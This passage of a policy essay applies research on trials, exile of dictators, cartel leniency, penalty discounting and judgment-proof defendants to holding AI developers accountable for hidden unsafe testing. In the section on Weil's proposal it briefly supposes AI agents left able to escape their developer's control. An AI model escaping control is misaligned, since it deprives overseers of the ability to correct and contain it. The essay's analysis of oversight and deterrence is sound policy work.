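Trials may also change the kind of abuse that governments commit. In *The Logic of Transitional Justice and State Repression*, Kitagawa and Bell (2022) studied countries during and after civil wars. Trials reduced political imprisonment and extrajudicial killings, which are relatively visible, but had much less effect on abuses that are harder to see. Some governments used trials in place of political imprisonment. The result fits poorly with Kim and Sikkink's finding on torture, which is usually hidden, though the two studies cover different sets of countries.

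If Kitagawa and Bell are right, the threat of punishment might reduce companies' visible accidents but leave their hidden unsafe conduct largely unchanged.

### Fear of trial can make rulers hold on

Kim and Sikkink left fully authoritarian countries out of their study because courts there rarely hold genuine trials. This was a reasonable choice, but it means their results cannot show whether the threat of trial kept other dictators in office.

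One way to find out is to look at which leaders go into exile. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii and Idi Amin of Uganda to Saudi Arabia. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric (2018) compares leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998, when British police arrested Pinochet and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court (ICC), the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, the leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile.

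Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), also finds that since 1998 civil conflicts have lasted longer under leaders responsible for atrocities, but that leaders have been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. The finding about exile is more convincing than the one about how often leaders commit atrocities, because it compares two groups of leaders in the same years. The atrocity finding compares two periods, and much besides international justice changed between them.

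In 2018 Krcmaric cited Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who would rather cling to power than live abroad. Assad fled to Russia only when rebels were about to take Damascus. Leaders now have fewer options for exile, but they can still find refuge with a government that ignores foreign warrants.

Trials in neighbouring countries can have a similar effect. Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015), in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, find that "personalist" dictatorships, in which power rests with one person, are less likely to become democracies when their neighbours prosecute. They find no such effect in other dictatorships. Their explanation, set out earlier in *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (2011), is that a personalist ruler usually lacks a strong party or a threatening army to protect him after he leaves.

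Kim and Sikkink found that trials in neighbouring countries also reduce repression. Repression fell about as much in a country with no trials of its own but four or more prosecuting neighbours as in a country that held trials itself. So a trial in one country might restrain the police in a neighbouring new democracy while entrenching a dictator in another neighbouring country.

Other work also suggests that the threat of trial can make leaders hold on to power. Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* describes a model by Monika Nalepa, who wrote the study of secret police files, and Emilia Powell. The model predicts that a dictator guilty of atrocities has almost no chance of resigning if the ICC is strong. In Guatemala, prosecutors tried to stop the anti-corruption candidate Bernardo Arévalo from taking office after he won the 2023 election. López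 and Dancy (2026), in *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future*, suggest that trials may have raised the stakes for the losers, because they could be sure of protection only while they held power. In their worldwide data, trials are associated with more civic activism but also more political polarisation.

### When does each effect dominate?

The threat of a trial should restrain people who have not yet committed a serious crime, because they can still retire safely if they behave well. Someone who has already committed one no longer has that option, so the same threat becomes a reason to stay in power. Krcmaric calls this the "justice dilemma".

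Escribà-Folch and Wright describe a problem of inconsistency over time. A society wants to threaten its rulers with punishment while they are deciding whether to use torture, and later to let them go unpunished. But rulers who expect forgiveness will not take the threat seriously. Promises of forgiveness are also unreliable. Menaldo (2014), in work on how outgoing elites protect themselves, notes that new rulers may promise not to harm their predecessors and then punish them anyway.

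The incentive to hold on to power should therefore be stronger than the deterrent when a leader is already guilty, has the means to stay and cannot get a credible promise of safety. In a company, heavy penalties for hiding incidents would give a new chief executive a good reason to report the first one promptly. But they would also give a chief executive who had already concealed a serious incident for two years more to lose from its discovery. A short period of leniency for old incidents, announced with the new penalties, might reduce that problem, but only if executives believed that the government would not repeat the offer.

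### How executives protect themselves

Executives have no troops, and a board can dismiss them quickly. They can still keep power by holding a majority of the votes, choosing a loyal successor or staying on as chair, as Tsuyoshi Kikukawa did at Olympus.

Executives can also arrange a safer exit. Delaware law lets a company pay an executive's legal costs, and sometimes fines and settlements, if the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers, which typically stops covering fraud only once a court has established it. Courts will enforce these contracts, so they are more reliable than most amnesties. They should make it easier to persuade an executive to leave, but they also weaken deterrence because someone else pays much of the bill.

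A company that fears litigation can start getting rid of records years before anyone sues. In 2008, when regulators were examining a planned advertising deal with Yahoo, Google told its staff to be careful about what they put in writing and set its internal chats to disappear by default. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve chats it should have kept for a lawsuit by the games company Epic. He allowed jurors to assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and they found against the company. Fear of litigation had clearly changed what Google kept, though nobody can say how much the missing chats would have mattered.

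A duty to keep records can counter this. American securities firms must preserve their business messages, and since 2021 the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose staff used private messaging apps. The SEC did not have to prove what the messages said. Proving that a record is missing is much easier than proving the misconduct it might have revealed, so a penalty is more likely and comes sooner. California's SB 53 contains no general duty to keep test logs or internal messages.

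### Rewarding the first to confess

The best evidence that leniency brings out hidden offences comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member to report a cartel before an investigation begins, or that company's employees if they cooperate. Only the first company is protected, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to about one a month.

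Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller instead examined how the number of discovered cartels changed over time. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump when the policy begins. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels left to find. American cases from 1985 to 2005 showed both changes. Miller used a model to estimate that detection rose by about 60% and cartel formation fell by about as much. These estimates depend heavily on the model, since they rest on a single policy change in one country.

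Leniency need not weaken deterrence if the government sets the discount correctly, as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In the earlier example, a company that stayed silent about a violation faced an expected cost of about $6.7 million. If the government set the penalty for confessing companies slightly below that, the company would prefer to confess, and breaking the law would still cost it almost as much as before.

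Unlike a cartel member, an AI developer that hides a failed test has no partner company that could report it first. To create a race, the developer would have to fear being reported first by its own employees, an outside auditor or a victim. The leniency policy for companies that buy an offender sets a deadline for reporting instead. Neither a race nor a deadline will persuade a chief executive to report if they expect to be prosecuted personally, so the cartel programme's protection for individuals is very important.

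### What delay does to deterrence

A penalty deters less when it is late and uncertain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an executive cares only about money and discounts the future at 10% a year, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. To deter a violation, the penalty multiplied by its probability, then divided by 1.1 once for each year of delay, must exceed the gain.

| | Late and unlikely | Early and likely |
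|---|---|---|
| Probability of the penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Delay | 8 years | 1 year |
| Value today of each $1 of penalty | 4.7 cents | 45 cents |
| Penalty needed to deter | About 21 times the gain | About 2.2 times the gain |

Suppose an executive would gain $10 million by hiding a failed test. To deter this, an early and likely penalty has to be about $22 million, while a late and unlikely one has to be about $214 million.

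The lower probability of punishment accounts for more of this gap than the longer delay does. It makes the required penalty five times as large, while the delay roughly doubles it. This agrees with the criminological research that Kim and Sikkink cite, in which the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. But delay also reduces the probability, because witnesses forget, limitation periods expire and companies lose their records.

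SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks very small by this measure. It would deter only violations worth less than about $455,000 to the developer if it were likely and came early, or about $47,000 if it were unlikely and came late. A prison sentence may deter where no realistic fine would, because an executive cannot simply offset it with profits.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

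Legislators could in theory make up for a low probability of punishment by raising the penalty, but a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when defendants are "judgment-proof", meaning that they cannot pay what a court might order. Such defendants take too little care and have little reason to buy full insurance, because they will never have to pay for part of the harm they risk.

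Suppose a developer's system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $300 million would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $500 million in expected damage, so society would want the developer to buy it. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, the safeguard reduces its expected liability by just $50 million, so the developer won't buy it.

The legal rule affects how much the developer must have to lose before it buys the safeguard. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it must have at least $60 billion to lose. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Buying the safeguard would then remove its liability, so $30 billion would be enough. Shavell's analysis therefore favours negligence for defendants who cannot pay in full, but courts must be able to tell what reasonable care is,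 and for advanced AI they often can't.

An AI disaster could do more damage than any company is worth. In Noema, Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills one million people. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, which would put the harm at about $13 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion before its stock market filing, and it would probably be worth very little after such a disaster.

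In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell concluded that rules enforced before an accident have an advantage over liability when offenders could not pay for the harm or would probably not be sued. Hidden and potentially catastrophic conduct meets both conditions. But Shavell also noted that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do, which favours liability.

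### Weil's proposal to charge for the risk early

Weil (2024) argues for keeping liability central in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a reply to three scholars who saw lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of catastrophe after smaller accidents, through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

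Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of causing a related $50 million accident. To make the developer expect a further $1 billion in costs, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million for the accident.

American courts could not easily do this today. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. The award in this example is 200 times the loss. Judges would also need a defensible estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that chance.

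Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also acknowledges that the method fails if a catastrophe is unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents, and that it cannot sensibly charge a developer for progress that pushed rivals to hurry. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that developers might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large risk. For example, a developer could stop its agents from posting on public websites but leave them able to escape. To address this, Weil would set the highest damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention would do most to prevent a catastrophe.

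A developer that faces a $10 billion bill for a near miss has a very strong reason to hide it. If only a third of near misses were discovered, about the rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the developer's expected cost would fall from $1 billion to about $333 million. A court could restore the expected cost to $1 billion by charging $30 billion for an incident the company had tried to conceal and $10 billion for one it reported. But many developers could not pay $30 billion, so Shavell's problem would arise again.

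Compulsory insurance would help with part of this, though no insurer could cover $13 trillion. Under Weil's framework, outlined in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, developers would have to carry more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. American nuclear operators already have to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a larger accident. An insurer that might have to pay would want to inspect a developer's tests, so some scrutiny would come before any harm.

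### Bringing accountability forward

Better information can make punishment more likely and faster without larger penalties. In the earlier illustration, moving from a one-in-ten chance after eight years to an even chance after one year cuts the penalty needed by about nine tenths. Mandatory company records, auditors who can see them and employees who can safely report what they know could all provide that information.

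There is good evidence that audits work when companies do not control the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For half of the plants required to have audits, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Both changes happened within two years, under the same owners and state government.

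If the companies that signed the White House accord choose and pay their own auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. AI tests are also harder to check than chimney smoke, because an auditor may not know which test to repeat.

Money, as well as protection, seems to encourage employees to report misconduct. In the American health industry, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the health industry's fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. An employee who reports a dangerous AI test has no similar reward unless the test also involved fraud against the government or a breach of securities law.

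These measures work best against conduct that someone inside the company already recognises as dangerous, and would do less against a catastrophe that nobody at the developer foresaw. Even if an auditor or employee sees the danger in time, someone must have the authority to stop the test, and the White House accord does not clearly give that authority to anyone outside the company.
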